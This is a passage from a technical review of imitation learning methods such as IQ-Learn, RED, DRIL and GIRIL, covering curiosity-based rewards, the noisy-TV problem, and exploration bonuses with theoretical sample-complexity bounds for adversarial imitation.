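r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

For example, suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 0, and both lead to a state with V = 1. The policy chooses the first action with probability 0.88. With γ = 0.99, the implied rewards are 1.01 and −0.99.

Because Q determines both the policy and the reward, the algorithm only has to find the Q that maximises

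E_expert[φ(r(s, a))] − (1 − γ)·E[V(s_0)]

where s_0 is the starting state and φ(x) = x − x²/(4α). The first term raises the rewards of demonstrated pairs, with a penalty on large values. The second lowers the value of the starting state, so Q cannot simply rate everything highly. This objective has a single maximum if Q can take any value for each state and action, but a neural network does not have that guarantee.

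IQ-Learn still has to compare the agent with the expert. For a given policy, the best reward under this objective is

r(s, a) = 2α·(1 − ρ_π(s, a) / ρ_E(s, a))

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the agent and the expert. With α = 0.5, a pair that the agent visits half as often as the expert earns 0.5, and one that it visits twice as often earns −1. For a pair the expert never visits, the formula has no lower limit. On continuous tasks, Garg and colleagues also apply the penalty on large rewards to the agent's own states, which makes training more stable.

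With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on Humanoid, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. The Atari results below used 20 demonstrations per game.

| Game | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| BeamRider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
| Qbert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods such as SQIL, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1. GAIL still scored close to random play after a million steps.

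The learned rewards were less accurate on images. Their correlation with the true rewards was 0.99 on Hopper but 0.67 on Pong. The learned rewards also depend on the environment's transitions, so they do not transfer easily to a changed environment.

### IQ-Learn with a tenth of a one-life demonstration

In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested IQ-Learn with far less data, giving each agent only 10% of a one-life demonstration. The paper mainly presents a method that adds exploration rewards to imitation, but an appendix gives IQ-Learn's scores on six Atari games.

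| Game | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 0 | 1,918 |
| Demon Attack | 88.5 | 8,820 |
| Battle Zone | 3,800 | 22,410 |
| Qbert | 225 | 6,246 |
| Krull | 4,500 | 6,520 |
| Star Gunner | 200 | 22,495 |

IQ-Learn reached 69% of the expert's score on Krull but no more than 17% on any other game. VAIL scored higher on all six games with the same amount of data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations were too limited for IQ-Learn. This is plausible because a tenth of one life covers only a short stretch of play, and the expert's occupancy measure is unknown for almost every screen outside it.

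These results differ greatly from the original ones. On Qbert, IQ-Learn scored 12,940 with 20 demonstrations and 225 with part of one demonstration. The two studies used different experts and may have used different training settings, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap.

### When the signal is flat or misleading

A familiarity reward gives little guidance to an agent that starts far from the demonstrations. In the Breakout example, a prediction error of 8 gives a RED reward of 0.0003, and an error of 4 gives 0.02. Moving from the first state to the second is progress, but it raises the reward by only about 0.02. DRIL's clipped reward is −1 in both states if the policies disagree in both.

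This may be why RED had to start from a cloned policy on HalfCheetah and Ant, while GAIL could start from a random one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GAIL's changing reward encourages exploration. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) also found that RED performed worse when expert data was sparse.

Li and colleagues add that RED can perform poorly in the large latent spaces of world models. Their method also uses the agent's data, which encourages exploration early in training but means the reward is no longer fixed.

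An unfamiliar image is not necessarily a sign of bad play. A cleared row of bricks changes far more pixels than a misplaced ball, so RED's predictor may have a larger error after good play than after a mistake. A change in lighting could make every screen unfamiliar and reduce the reward for all of them.

SQIL is also vulnerable to irrelevant features, because its Q-function can learn to use them to recognise the demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues' control agents, which had the same fixed rewards as SQIL, failed on the lifting task with distractors.

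DRIL's five networks have the same design and similar training data, so they may all make the same mistake on an unfamiliar screen. Brantley and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is at most 3uκεH, where u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert then takes over, and ε is the training error. The factor κ grows as the policies' disagreement outside the demonstrations shrinks. In a three-state example, the policies choose at random where they have no data, so their variance is 1/12 and κ is at most 12. If all five policies agree on an action in a reachable state that the expert never visits, κ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the gap.

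Disagreement can also go undetected when actions are continuous. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) applies DRIL to an agent that controls steering and acceleration. It measures the variance of the five policies' predicted actions only in the direction of the action the agent takes. Suppose some policies predict a left turn and others a right turn, but all predict the same acceleration. If the agent accelerates without steering, the measured disagreement is zero, even though no policy predicted going straight.

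### Rewards from energy and diffusion models

One way to avoid a flat reward is to learn it at several noise levels. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) adds different amounts of noise to the expert's motion data and learns an *energy function* for each amount. This function is low where data is common and high where it is rare. Strong noise spreads the data widely, so the energy can guide an agent whose motion is still poor. Weak noise allows a more precise comparison with the expert. NEAR gradually switches between these functions during training.

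NEAR learns from motion recordings that do not include actions, and its reward does not require a discriminator. Its results were comparable on several measures to those of *AMP*, the adversarial method for imitating motion clips, when simulated humanoids learned locomotion and martial arts. The inputs were motion data, so the comparison does not test whether energy functions remain reliable on images.

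A diffusion model's prediction error can also measure familiarity. The model learns to predict the noise added to data, and its error tends to be smaller on data like its training examples. *SD2AIL* (2025) averages exp(−error) over several noise levels to obtain D, which it uses in GAIL's reward. With a single noise level, an error of 0.1 gives D = 0.90 and a reward of 2.35, while an error of 2 gives D = 0.14 and a reward of 0.15. *SD2AIL* also uses the model to generate synthetic demonstrations.

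A related method, DRAIL, gives the diffusion model a label for either the expert or the agent and compares the two errors. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts it to judge transitions between states instead of state-action pairs:

D = 1 / (1 + exp(error with expert label − error with agent label))

If the errors are 0.3 with the expert label and 0.8 with the agent label, D is 0.62 and the reward is 0.97. As long as both errors stay between 0 and 1, D stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so the reward cannot vanish. But training pushes the two errors apart, and nothing in the formula keeps them between 0 and 1. The paper describes DRAIL's reward as more robust than a GAN-style discriminator's and less prone to overfitting to the demonstrations.

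Both diffusion methods still train the model against the agent's latest data, so their rewards keep changing. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) also uses adversarial training, with a discriminator based on flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion.

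## Rewarding transitions that the demonstrations do not predict

RED and GIRIL, Yu and colleagues' method, both train a network on the demonstrations, but RED rewards the agent where the network's error is small and GIRIL where it is large. GIRIL agents outscored the expert on several Atari games after learning from part of a single game. Much of this success may come from curiosity, which often raises Atari scores without any demonstrations.

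### Curiosity as prediction error

Curiosity methods usually train a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. After each step, the agent receives the squared prediction error as its intrinsic reward:

r = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here f is the model's prediction and φ(s′) describes the state that followed, either as pixels or as a shorter list of features. The model keeps training on the agent's experience. If the agent visits the same place many times, the error there might fall from 4 to 0.1, so the agent has to go elsewhere to get more reward.

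The choice of φ matters. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared pixels with three kinds of features. Predicting pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because errors in small, irrelevant details made up most of the reward. Features from a network with fixed random weights and *inverse dynamics features* both worked surprisingly well. A network learns inverse dynamics features by predicting the action that led from one state to the next. These features tend to describe only what the agent can control, so they may leave out important things that it cannot affect immediately.

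### CDIL: a curiosity model trained on demonstrations

Curiosity becomes an imitation reward if the model trains only on the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues built a baseline of this kind, curiosity-driven imitation learning (CDIL), from an existing exploration method called the intrinsic curiosity module. It works as follows:

1. A network turns the states s and s′ into features φ(s) and φ(s′).
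2. An inverse model predicts the expert's action from both sets of features.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action.
4. All three networks train on the demonstrations to reduce the sum of the two prediction errors, and then stop learning.
5. The agent practises in the game with PPO, and its reward is the forward model's error.

Because the model no longer learns, the reward for a transition does not decrease when the agent repeats it. A transition now counts as familiar if it resembles the demonstrations, regardless of how often the agent has seen it.

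Yu and colleagues identify two weaknesses in CDIL. The model can overfit when trained on so little data, and it always gives the same reward for the same transition, which they argue limits exploration.

### How GIRIL computes its reward

GIRIL stands for generative intrinsic reward driven imitation learning. It replaces CDIL's networks with a conditional variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose code is random. The encoder receives two successive states, s and s′, and outputs a distribution q(z | s, s′) over codes z. The code has one number per possible action, and a softmax function turns these numbers into action probabilities â. The decoder receives s and the code, and predicts s′. Training on the demonstrations maximises

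E_q[log p(s′ | z, s)] − KL(q(z | s, s′) ‖ p(z | s)) − α·KL(q(â | s, s′) ‖ π_E(a | s))

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the next state, s′. The second keeps the code close to what a third network, p(z | s), predicts from the current state alone, which limits how much the code can reveal about s′. The third term pulls the action probabilities towards the expert's action, with α = 100 on Atari. The code therefore has to describe the action.

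When the agent practises, GIRIL mixes its real action a with a sampled â:

ã = β·a + (1 − β)·â

The decoder predicts the next state ŝ′ from s and ã, and the reward is

r = λ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

with λ = 1. When β is below 1, the same transition can receive different rewards because each code is a random sample. Yu and colleagues call this a family of reward functions. When β = 1, the decoder receives only the agent's real action, and the encoder plays no part in the reward.

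#### One step in Breakout

Suppose Breakout's four actions are stay, launch, left and right, and the agent moves right, so a = (0, 0, 0, 1). The encoder samples the code (0.2, −1.0, 0.5, 2.0), which the softmax turns into â = (0.11, 0.03, 0.16, 0.70). With β = 0.9, the decoder receives ã = (0.01, 0.00, 0.02, 0.97).

GIRIL scales pixel values to between −1 and 1. Consider the error in the newest 84 × 84 frame for three invented transitions:

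- **The transition appears in the demonstration.** The prediction is off by 0.01 at each of the 7,056 pixels, so the squared error is 0.7.
- **The ball is in an unexpected place.** Eight pixels are wrong by the full range of 2, which adds 32.
- **A row of bricks is missing.** Every recorded screen shows this row, so the decoder wrongly fills it in. If 400 pixels are off by 1, this adds 400.

The table compares GIRIL's reward with the one that RED's formula would give for the same errors, with σ = 0.05.

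| Transition | GIRIL's reward | RED's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Ball in an unexpected place | 33 | 0.20 |
| Row of bricks missing | 401 | 0.000000002 |

GIRIL's reward is highest where the agent departs from the demonstrations. With β = 1, an agent that replayed a recording the decoder fitted perfectly would earn 0 at every step, which is the lowest possible reward because a squared error is never negative. The reward also doesn't distinguish good departures from bad ones. The agent earns more for clearing a row of bricks than for moving the ball only because the bricks cover more pixels.

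### Six games with one-life demonstrations

Yu and colleagues tested GIRIL on six Atari games. Each agent learned from a one-life demonstration, ranging from 562 steps in Seaquest to 1,875 in Beam Rider, then practised for 50 million steps. They averaged the results over five runs.

| | Q*bert | Breakout | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 159.7 | 1.3 | 75.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 298.4 | 0.9 | 155.2 |
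| GAIL | 8,737.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| VAIL | 10,862.3 | 36.1 | 312.9 |
| CDIL | 30,070.8 | 369.2 | 897.7 |
| GIRIL | 42,705.7 | 426.9 | 2,022.4 |
| Recording | 8,150.0 | 305.0 | 440.0 |
| Expert | 13,441.5 | 346.4 | 1,898.8 |

GIRIL also beat the expert by about a third on Space Invaders and Beam Rider, and roughly matched it on Kung Fu Master (23,544 against 23,489). CDIL, which uses a simpler curiosity reward, beat the expert on three of the six games.

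The expert was a PPO agent trained on the true score for 10 million steps. The imitators trained for five times as long, so outscoring the expert does not mean that GIRIL's reward is a better training signal than the true score.

#### How much depends on the settings

The scores in the table come from β = 1, so the sampled action code did not contribute to them. Lower values of β gave the best results on three games, but the gains over β = 1 were only 12% on Space Invaders, 6% on Beam Rider and 1% on Kung Fu Master.

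On Seaquest, the score fell from 2,022.4 at β = 1 to 526.4 at β = 0.999 and 355.6 at β = 0.9. The change from 1 to 0.999 is unlikely to have removed three quarters of the score, because it alters each number in the decoder's input by at most 0.001.

A more likely cause is the scale of the reward. On the other five games, Yu and colleagues divided the rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sum. The Seaquest score was 2,022.4 without this division and 731.8 with it. They do not state whether they divided the rewards for the lower values of β. If they did, the comparable drop is from 731.8 to 526.4.

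GIRIL beat the expert on five games with division and on four without. The claim that it beat the expert on all six holds only if one uses the true score to choose the better version for each game. With division, CDIL did better than GIRIL on Seaquest.

VAIL's results depended on its settings too. The table uses an information constraint of 0.2, but with 0.5, the value Peng and colleagues used in their imitation experiments, VAIL scored 54,247 on Q*bert, higher than GIRIL, and 1,747 on Seaquest. It still scored only 27.2 on Breakout, so GIRIL's advantage is clearest there.

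### Fifteen games with more demonstrations

Cai and colleagues tested GIRIL alongside HashReward, with 20 demonstrations per game and 10 million steps of practice. Five of their 15 games also appear in the original GIRIL experiment. The table shows GIRIL's score in each study as a percentage of the expert's.

| Game | Yu and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 131 | 139 |
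| Space Invaders | 135 | 74 |
| Breakout | 123 | 43 |
| Seaquest | 107 | 34 |
| Q*bert | 318 | 22 |

GIRIL had the highest score of any imitation method on Beam Rider and Space Invaders, but it scored below plain GAIL on 11 of the 15 games. It averaged −20.14 on Pong, where −21 means losing every point. On Boxing it scored −3.64, while the expert scored 95.7, and on Enduro it scored 0.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

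- **Practice.** Cai and colleagues trained the agents for a fifth as long. This may matter on some games, but it is probably not the whole explanation for Q*bert. In later runs by Zhao and colleagues, GIRIL overtook a somewhat stronger Q*bert expert after about 5 million steps and stayed ahead.
- **Reward scale.** Cai and colleagues scaled all rewards to between 0 and 1. If they did this by dividing by the largest error, a single huge error would shrink all the others. In the Breakout example, the reward for an unexpected ball position would be 0.08.
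- **Pretraining.** They trained GIRIL's autoencoder in advance on 40 million frames. If these included random play, as they did for HashReward, GIRIL's model would already predict much of what an unskilled agent does, leaving less reward to guide early learning.
- **Experts.** Their experts were DQN agents (a form of Q-learning with a deep network) instead of PPO agents, and their Breakout and Q*bert experts scored less than half as much as those of Yu and colleagues.

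The Pong result may have another explanation, unrelated to these differences. The expert averaged 21 points with no variation, so it never lost a point in the evaluated games. If it never lost one in the demonstrations either, they never showed the ball getting past its paddle or the opponent's score going up. A model trained on them would predict these events badly, so GIRIL would reward the agent for missing the ball. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with GIRIL's score, which was close to the minimum. Breakout is different because losing all five lives returns the player to the opening screens, which the demonstrations cover well.

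### Curiosity without demonstrations

Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games using only curiosity. The agents never saw a demonstration, the score or a signal that the game had ended. With inverse dynamics features, they scored higher than random play on about 75% of the games, and with random features on about 70%.

In Breakout, these agents learned to break bricks and stay alive. Burda and colleagues attribute both behaviors to novelty. As the ball breaks more bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the complete wall, which the model already predicts well, so the agent earns more reward by staying alive. Game designers tend to reward players for reaching new places and situations, so seeking novelty often raises the score.

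Curiosity does not reliably lead to higher scores. Curious agents did worse than random play on some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. On Pong, they prolonged the rallies instead of trying to win, so the games grew longer while the score levelled off. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the emulator broke down.

Random play is also easy to beat. In *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) compared Burda and colleagues' results on 47 games with those of an agent that received a small constant reward for staying alive.

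| Reward | Games above random play | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, inverse dynamics features | 34 | 5 |
| Curiosity, random features | 36 | 6 |
| Constant reward for survival | 26 | 8 |

Curiosity helped on more games than the constant reward did, but reached human level on fewer. The constant-reward agent used a different learning algorithm and knew when a game had ended, so the comparison is only approximate. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-game signal to avoid a bias toward survival. Yu and colleagues do not mention removing it, so part of GIRIL's success may come from this bias. GIRIL also scored 990 out of 1,000 on a pole-balancing task, in which the agent only has to survive.

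### Attraction to unpredictable noise

Prediction error can be high either because the model has yet to learn something or because nobody could predict it. In the *noisy-TV problem*, an agent finds a television that shows random images and keeps watching because it can never predict the next one.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) quantifies the problem on a 30 × 30 grid. In half of the cells, every visit produces 200 random binary values. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for each value, so the squared error is always 200 × 0.25 = 50. In the other half, the observations are fixed and the error can fall to zero. An agent rewarded for squared error would eventually receive 50 per step in the random half and almost nothing elsewhere.

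Burda and colleagues placed a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent also received a reward for reaching the goal. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The researchers did not see this problem in their experiments on Atari games, which contain little randomness.

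The problem remains in recent work. *CIG* (2026) tests exploration methods in environments where the agent chooses when to trigger random images but cannot control what appears. These images trap agents that seek prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) added an action to Mountain Car that freezes the car and returns a random observation. Curiosity with inverse dynamics features, the kind CDIL uses, visited 91% of the state space's 100 regions without this action, but only 13% with it.

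Hou and colleagues' remedy is to reward improvement in prediction instead of error:

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If training reduces the error on a transition from 0.10 to 0.05, the reward is log(0.10/0.05) ≈ 0.69. If the error on random images stays at 0.25, the reward is 0. In Mountain Car, this method covered 77% of the regions without noise and 67% with it. In Atari tests, added noise lowered the method's score by 3.9% on Space Invaders and did not lower it on Ms. Pac-Man.

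The remedy would not work for GIRIL or CDIL as they stand. Their models stop learning before the agent starts to practise, so the improvement would be zero everywhere. A frozen model can also extend the noisy-television problem to any transition that the demonstrations do not cover, even a perfectly predictable one, because the model never learns to predict it. The agent can then repeat that transition indefinitely for the same reward.

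### Does the reward contain the expert's intention?

Yu and colleagues argue that even a short recording shows what the player is trying to do. GIRIL's encoder learns to infer the expert's actions from successive states, and its decoder learns which states those actions lead to. Yu and colleagues argue that the encoder and decoder together give the agent a sense of the expert's intention and an incentive to explore beyond the demonstrations.

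One weakness of this argument is that working out which action moved the paddle to the right mostly requires knowledge of how the game works, which is the same for a good player and a bad one. The part of the objective that depends most directly on the expert's preferences trains the action code, which does not enter the reward when β = 1. The decoder does depend on what the expert did, because it trains only on states and actions from the demonstrations, but the better it predicts those transitions, the lower the reward for repeating them.

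The demonstration can still be useful as a record of what is already familiar. In a game where progress brings new screens, if the model predicts the first few hundred steps well, the agent will be rewarded for getting beyond them. The model does not need to capture any intention, and a recording of a weaker player who reached the same screens might work just as well.

Yu and colleagues' tests with more data fit this explanation. They trained GIRIL on one, five and ten recordings of full games. On Breakout, it scored 413.9, 384.4 and 415.0, about the same as with a recording of one life. On Space Invaders, its score fell from 1,073.8 to 977.6 and then 910.3. More recordings should make the expert's intention clearer if the reward expresses it, but they only make more of the game familiar if the reward is mainly for departures from the demonstrations. But GIRIL already outscored the expert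 with one recording, so there may have been little room for improvement. GAIL, which does try to match the expert, improved from 1,409 to 8,842 with ten demonstrations on a double-pendulum balancing task.

The amount of data also mattered little when Zhao and colleagues gave GIRIL only a tenth of a one-life demonstration, or about 79 steps of Q*bert. GIRIL averaged 76,491, compared with 42,706 in the original experiment. The higher average does not show that less data is better, because the new version predicted features instead of pixels, learned from a different expert, and had scores that varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 81,265. Still, 79 steps seem unlikely to convey a strategy for scoring several times as much as the expert. On Star Gunner, however, GIRIL scored only 542, while the expert averaged 22,495.

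Zhao's team, which included two of GIRIL's three creators, Yu and Tsang, acknowledges that its method, which includes GIRIL's reward, assumes a task in which seeking novelty is useful. The team attributes performance beyond the demonstrations both to the match between novelty and the game's score and to the algorithm's ability to extrapolate the expert's intention. The improvement was smaller on simulated robots, where novelty may be a poorer guide to the task.

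Neither team trained the same reward model on random play instead of the expert's recording. That comparison would show directly how much of GIRIL's score depends on learning from an expert.

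## Exploration bonuses in adversarial imitation

An *exploration bonus* shrinks as the agent gathers data, so it changes where the agent practises without permanently changing its goal. GIRIL's reward for an unfamiliar transition, by contrast, stays the same however often the agent repeats it. In adversarial imitation, exploration bonuses are meant to help the agent match the expert with less practice.

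### Why imitation requires exploration

Demonstrations show which states the expert reaches, but not how to reach them from elsewhere. In the earlier two-step example, the matching method inferred the expert's unrecorded action from the known transitions, since the other action led to the bad state. An agent that does not know the transitions has to try both actions.

Errors in the discriminator's reward are another reason to explore. The discriminator trains only on states from the demonstrations and from the agent's own play, so its output for any other state is unreliable. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for one unvisited state and 0.05 for another, when both should be 0.5. The agent heads for the first state and collects new data there, so later updates tend to correct the overestimate. It avoids the second state, so the underestimate can persist.

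Many exploration methods therefore deliberately overestimate the value of states and actions on which the agent has little data. This principle is *optimism*.

### A count-based bonus

Suppose an agent is in a state that the demonstrations do not cover. Moving left has led to an expert-like state in 30 of 100 attempts, and moving right failed on its only attempt. An agent that chooses the action with the higher success rate so far will always move left, even if moving right would succeed 80% of the time.

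A count-based bonus adds c/√n to each average, where n is the number of attempts and c sets the bonus's strength. The typical error of an average also shrinks as 1/√n, so the bonus roughly covers the likely error in the agent's estimate. The table uses c = 1.

| Action | Attempts | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Right, at first | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
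| Right, if 20 of 25 attempts succeed | 25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Right, if all 7 attempts fail | 7 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The agent now tries moving right and continues if that works. If it keeps failing, it goes back to moving left after six more attempts, so a wrong choice does little harm.

Counting is of little use on images, because an agent rarely sees exactly the same Breakout screen twice. For large state spaces, the theory replaces the count with a measure of how well the existing data determine the value of a new state-action pair z. Zhao and colleagues use

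D²(z) = max over f₁, f₂ of (f₁(z) − f₂(z))² / (Σ_i (f₁(z_i) − f₂(z_i))² + λ)

where f₁ and f₂ are candidate value functions, the z_i are the pairs in the agent's data, and λ is a positive constant. D is large if two candidates nearly agree on all the data but disagree about z. If they can differ by 1 at z and nowhere else, D² is 1/(n + λ), which gives back the count-based bonus. If all the candidates depend only on the ball and paddle, a screen with a new pattern of bricks but familiar positions gets almost no bonus.

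The *generalised eluder dimension* is the sum of D², capped at 1 per step, over the worst possible sequence of pairs. It measures how long new data can remain informative. For a table of values, it is roughly the number of entries, up to logarithmic factors.

### Demonstrations and practice are separate costs

A method's *expert sample complexity* is the number of demonstrations it needs to reduce the imitation gap to ε, and its *interaction complexity* is the number of practice episodes it needs to do so. *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by splitting the imitation gap into a policy error and a reward error.

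Suppose the expert's true return is 10 and the agent's is 6, while under the inferred reward they earn 8 and 5. The policy error is 8 − 5 = 3, and the agent can reduce it by practising. The reward error is (10 − 6) − (8 − 5) = 1, the part of the true gap that the inferred reward does not capture. Practice alone cannot remove this error, because the learner must estimate the expert's return under each candidate reward from a limited number of demonstrations.

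### Guarantees for linear models

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, assume that the transition probabilities and the reward are weighted sums of d known features. Their optimistic algorithm, OGAP, has an average imitation gap over K practice episodes of at most about

H²d^(3/2) / √K + H^(3/2)d / √N

where N is the number of demonstrations and each step pays at most 1. Four times as much practice halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

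With the 35 memory variables of Breakout as features (d = 35) and a horizon of H = 100 steps, N must exceed Hd² = 122,500 before the second term falls below the maximum attainable return, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Liu and colleagues also analyse an agent that cannot practise but has an additional fixed dataset. Their algorithm for this case is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions. Optimism makes sense only if the agent can try an action and find out whether the high estimate was wrong.

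Some earlier guarantees avoided the exploration problem by assuming *persistent excitation*, which means that every policy the algorithm produces visits every direction of the feature space often enough. If each state-action pair has its own feature, any deterministic policy violates this assumption, because it never tries the other actions. *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024) removes the assumption. For tasks with a discount factor, it also reduces the number of interactions needed to reach error ε from order 1/ε⁵ to order 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many interactions instead of 32.

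For tasks with a fixed horizon, the BRIG algorithm needs about H²d/ε² demonstrations and H⁴d³/ε² practice episodes. In the Breakout example, reaching an imitation gap of a tenth of the attainable return would require about 3,500 demonstrations, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, reduce the interaction required for discounted tasks to 1/ε² as well. Additive bonuses can become so large in barely explored states that the value estimates grow without limit. To avoid this, their algorithm treats an uncertain action as if it led, with probability p, to an imaginary "heaven" state that gives the maximum reward forever. The more uncertain the action, the closer p is to 1.

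Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and γ = 0.99, so heaven is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the ordinary estimate plus its bonus is 500 and p = 0.99, the new estimate is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 100 = 104. The action still looks attractive, but its estimated value is now close to the maximum possible return of 100.

### General function classes: OPT-AIL

Linear models exclude neural networks that learn their own features. The 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues introduces OPT-AIL, which allows general classes of reward and value functions. After each practice episode, it does the following:

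1. It updates the reward to separate the expert's return from the returns of *all* earlier policies, not only the latest one.
2. It fits a value function Q to the agent's data under the new reward by minimising the error in Q's predictions minus λ times the value of the starting state.
3. It adopts the policy that picks the action with the highest Q.

The subtracted term in step 2 provides the optimism without counting anything. Suppose two value functions have prediction errors of 0.10 and 0.12, and value the starting state at 5 and 9. With λ = 0.01, their objectives are 0.05 and 0.03, so OPT-AIL chooses the second. The two functions fit the data almost equally well, and acting on the more optimistic one will show whether it is right.

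The guarantee requires about H²·log 𝒩(R)/ε² demonstrations, where 𝒩(R) is the covering number of the reward class, the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate reward closely. It also requires about H⁴·d_G·log(𝒩(Q)𝒩(R))/ε² practice episodes, where 𝒩(Q) is the covering number of the value functions and d_G measures how hard the environment is to explore.

The main assumptions are:

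- The reward class contains the true reward.
- For every candidate reward, the value class contains the optimal value function.
- Applying one step of the value calculation to any function in the value class gives another function in the class.
- d_G is small.

The third assumption, *Bellman completeness*, is hard to verify for a neural network. Xu and colleagues expect that newer techniques could remove it.

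After 500,000 steps of practice, a neural-network version of OPT-AIL matched or exceeded earlier methods, including IQ-Learn, on all eight simulated control tasks tested. The tasks used physical measurements as inputs. With a single demonstration, OPT-AIL was the only method to reach or approach the expert's score on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop. These comparisons are between complete methods, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from optimism.

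### Learning the transitions: MB-AIL

In October 2025, Li and colleagues analysed MB-AIL, the model-based method whose guarantees do not worsen with the horizon. MB-AIL keeps every transition model that fits the agent's data almost as well as the best one, then chooses the policy and model that together give the highest return under the current reward. If the chosen model overestimates the return, the next episode provides evidence against it.

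The table below compares the leading terms of the four guarantees for fixed horizons, ignoring constants and most logarithms. The reward at each step is at most 1. Here σ_E² is the variance of the expert's total return, σ² is the largest variance for any policy the algorithm considers, and 𝒩(P) measures the size of the class of transition models. The eluder dimension d_E plays a similar role to d_G.

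| Method | Functions | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGAP | linear | H³d²/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² |
| BRIG | linear | H²d/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | general | H²·log 𝒩(R)/ε² | H⁴·d_G·log(𝒩(Q)𝒩(R))/ε² |
| MB-AIL | general | σ_E²·log 𝒩(R)/ε² | σ²·(d_E·log 𝒩(P) + log 𝒩(R))/ε² |

The variances in MB-AIL's bounds can reach H²/4, but they are zero if the environment and the policies are deterministic. In that case, the number of demonstrations grows only as 1/ε. If we rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible variance is 0.25, so at ε = 0.01, σ_E²/ε² can reach 2,500, compared with 1/ε = 100 in the deterministic case.

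Li and colleagues also prove that, on the hardest problems, every imitation method needs at least about σ²·(log|P|)²·exp(−N)/ε² practice episodes, where |P| is the number of candidate transition models. With few demonstrations, MB-AIL comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum. The factor exp(−N) falls to about 1/22,000 with N = 10 demonstrations. This does not prove that ten demonstrations make practice unnecessary, because a method may need more episodes than the lower bound.

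#### When practice reduces the need for demonstrations

Like inverse reinforcement learning, MB-AIL can work with fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning if the possible rewards are simpler than the possible policies. It uses the demonstrations only to narrow down the reward, and learns the transitions from practice. If there is only one candidate reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

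Li and colleagues checked this on the walking robot Walker2d by shrinking the networks. Halving the width of the reward network hardly changed the score (4,110 against 4,170), while cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width reduced it to 705.

Cloning has the advantage when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random. It only has to learn which action the expert takes in each state, so the number of demonstrations it needs still grows as 1/ε. MB-AIL has to estimate how often the expert visits each state. That estimate depends partly on which demonstrations happened to be recorded, and the number needed grows as 1/ε².

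With 64 demonstrations, MB-AIL reached its best performance on three simulated robots in far fewer practice steps than OPT-AIL: about 60,000 instead of 210,000 on Hopper, 120,000 instead of 320,000 on Walker2d, and 90,000 instead of 220,000 on Humanoid. On Humanoid, it scored 5,816, close to the expert's 5,885, while OPT-AIL scored 2,014 and GAIL 1,614. Each result is an average of three runs, and none of the tasks uses images.

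### Faster rates with regularisation

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues combined an exploration bonus with two regularisation penalties. One, with strength τ, keeps the policy close to a reference policy, which can be uniform or come from behaviour cloning. The other discourages large rewards on both the expert's and the agent's data. Their 1/K + 1/N bound on the regularised gap holds for fixed penalty strengths, even if the expert acts randomly.

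The policy penalty speeds up learning because it makes the error from imperfect planning proportional to the *square* of the bonus. If the bonus in episode k is 1/√k, for example, it averages about 0.02 over 10,000 episodes, while its square averages about 0.001.

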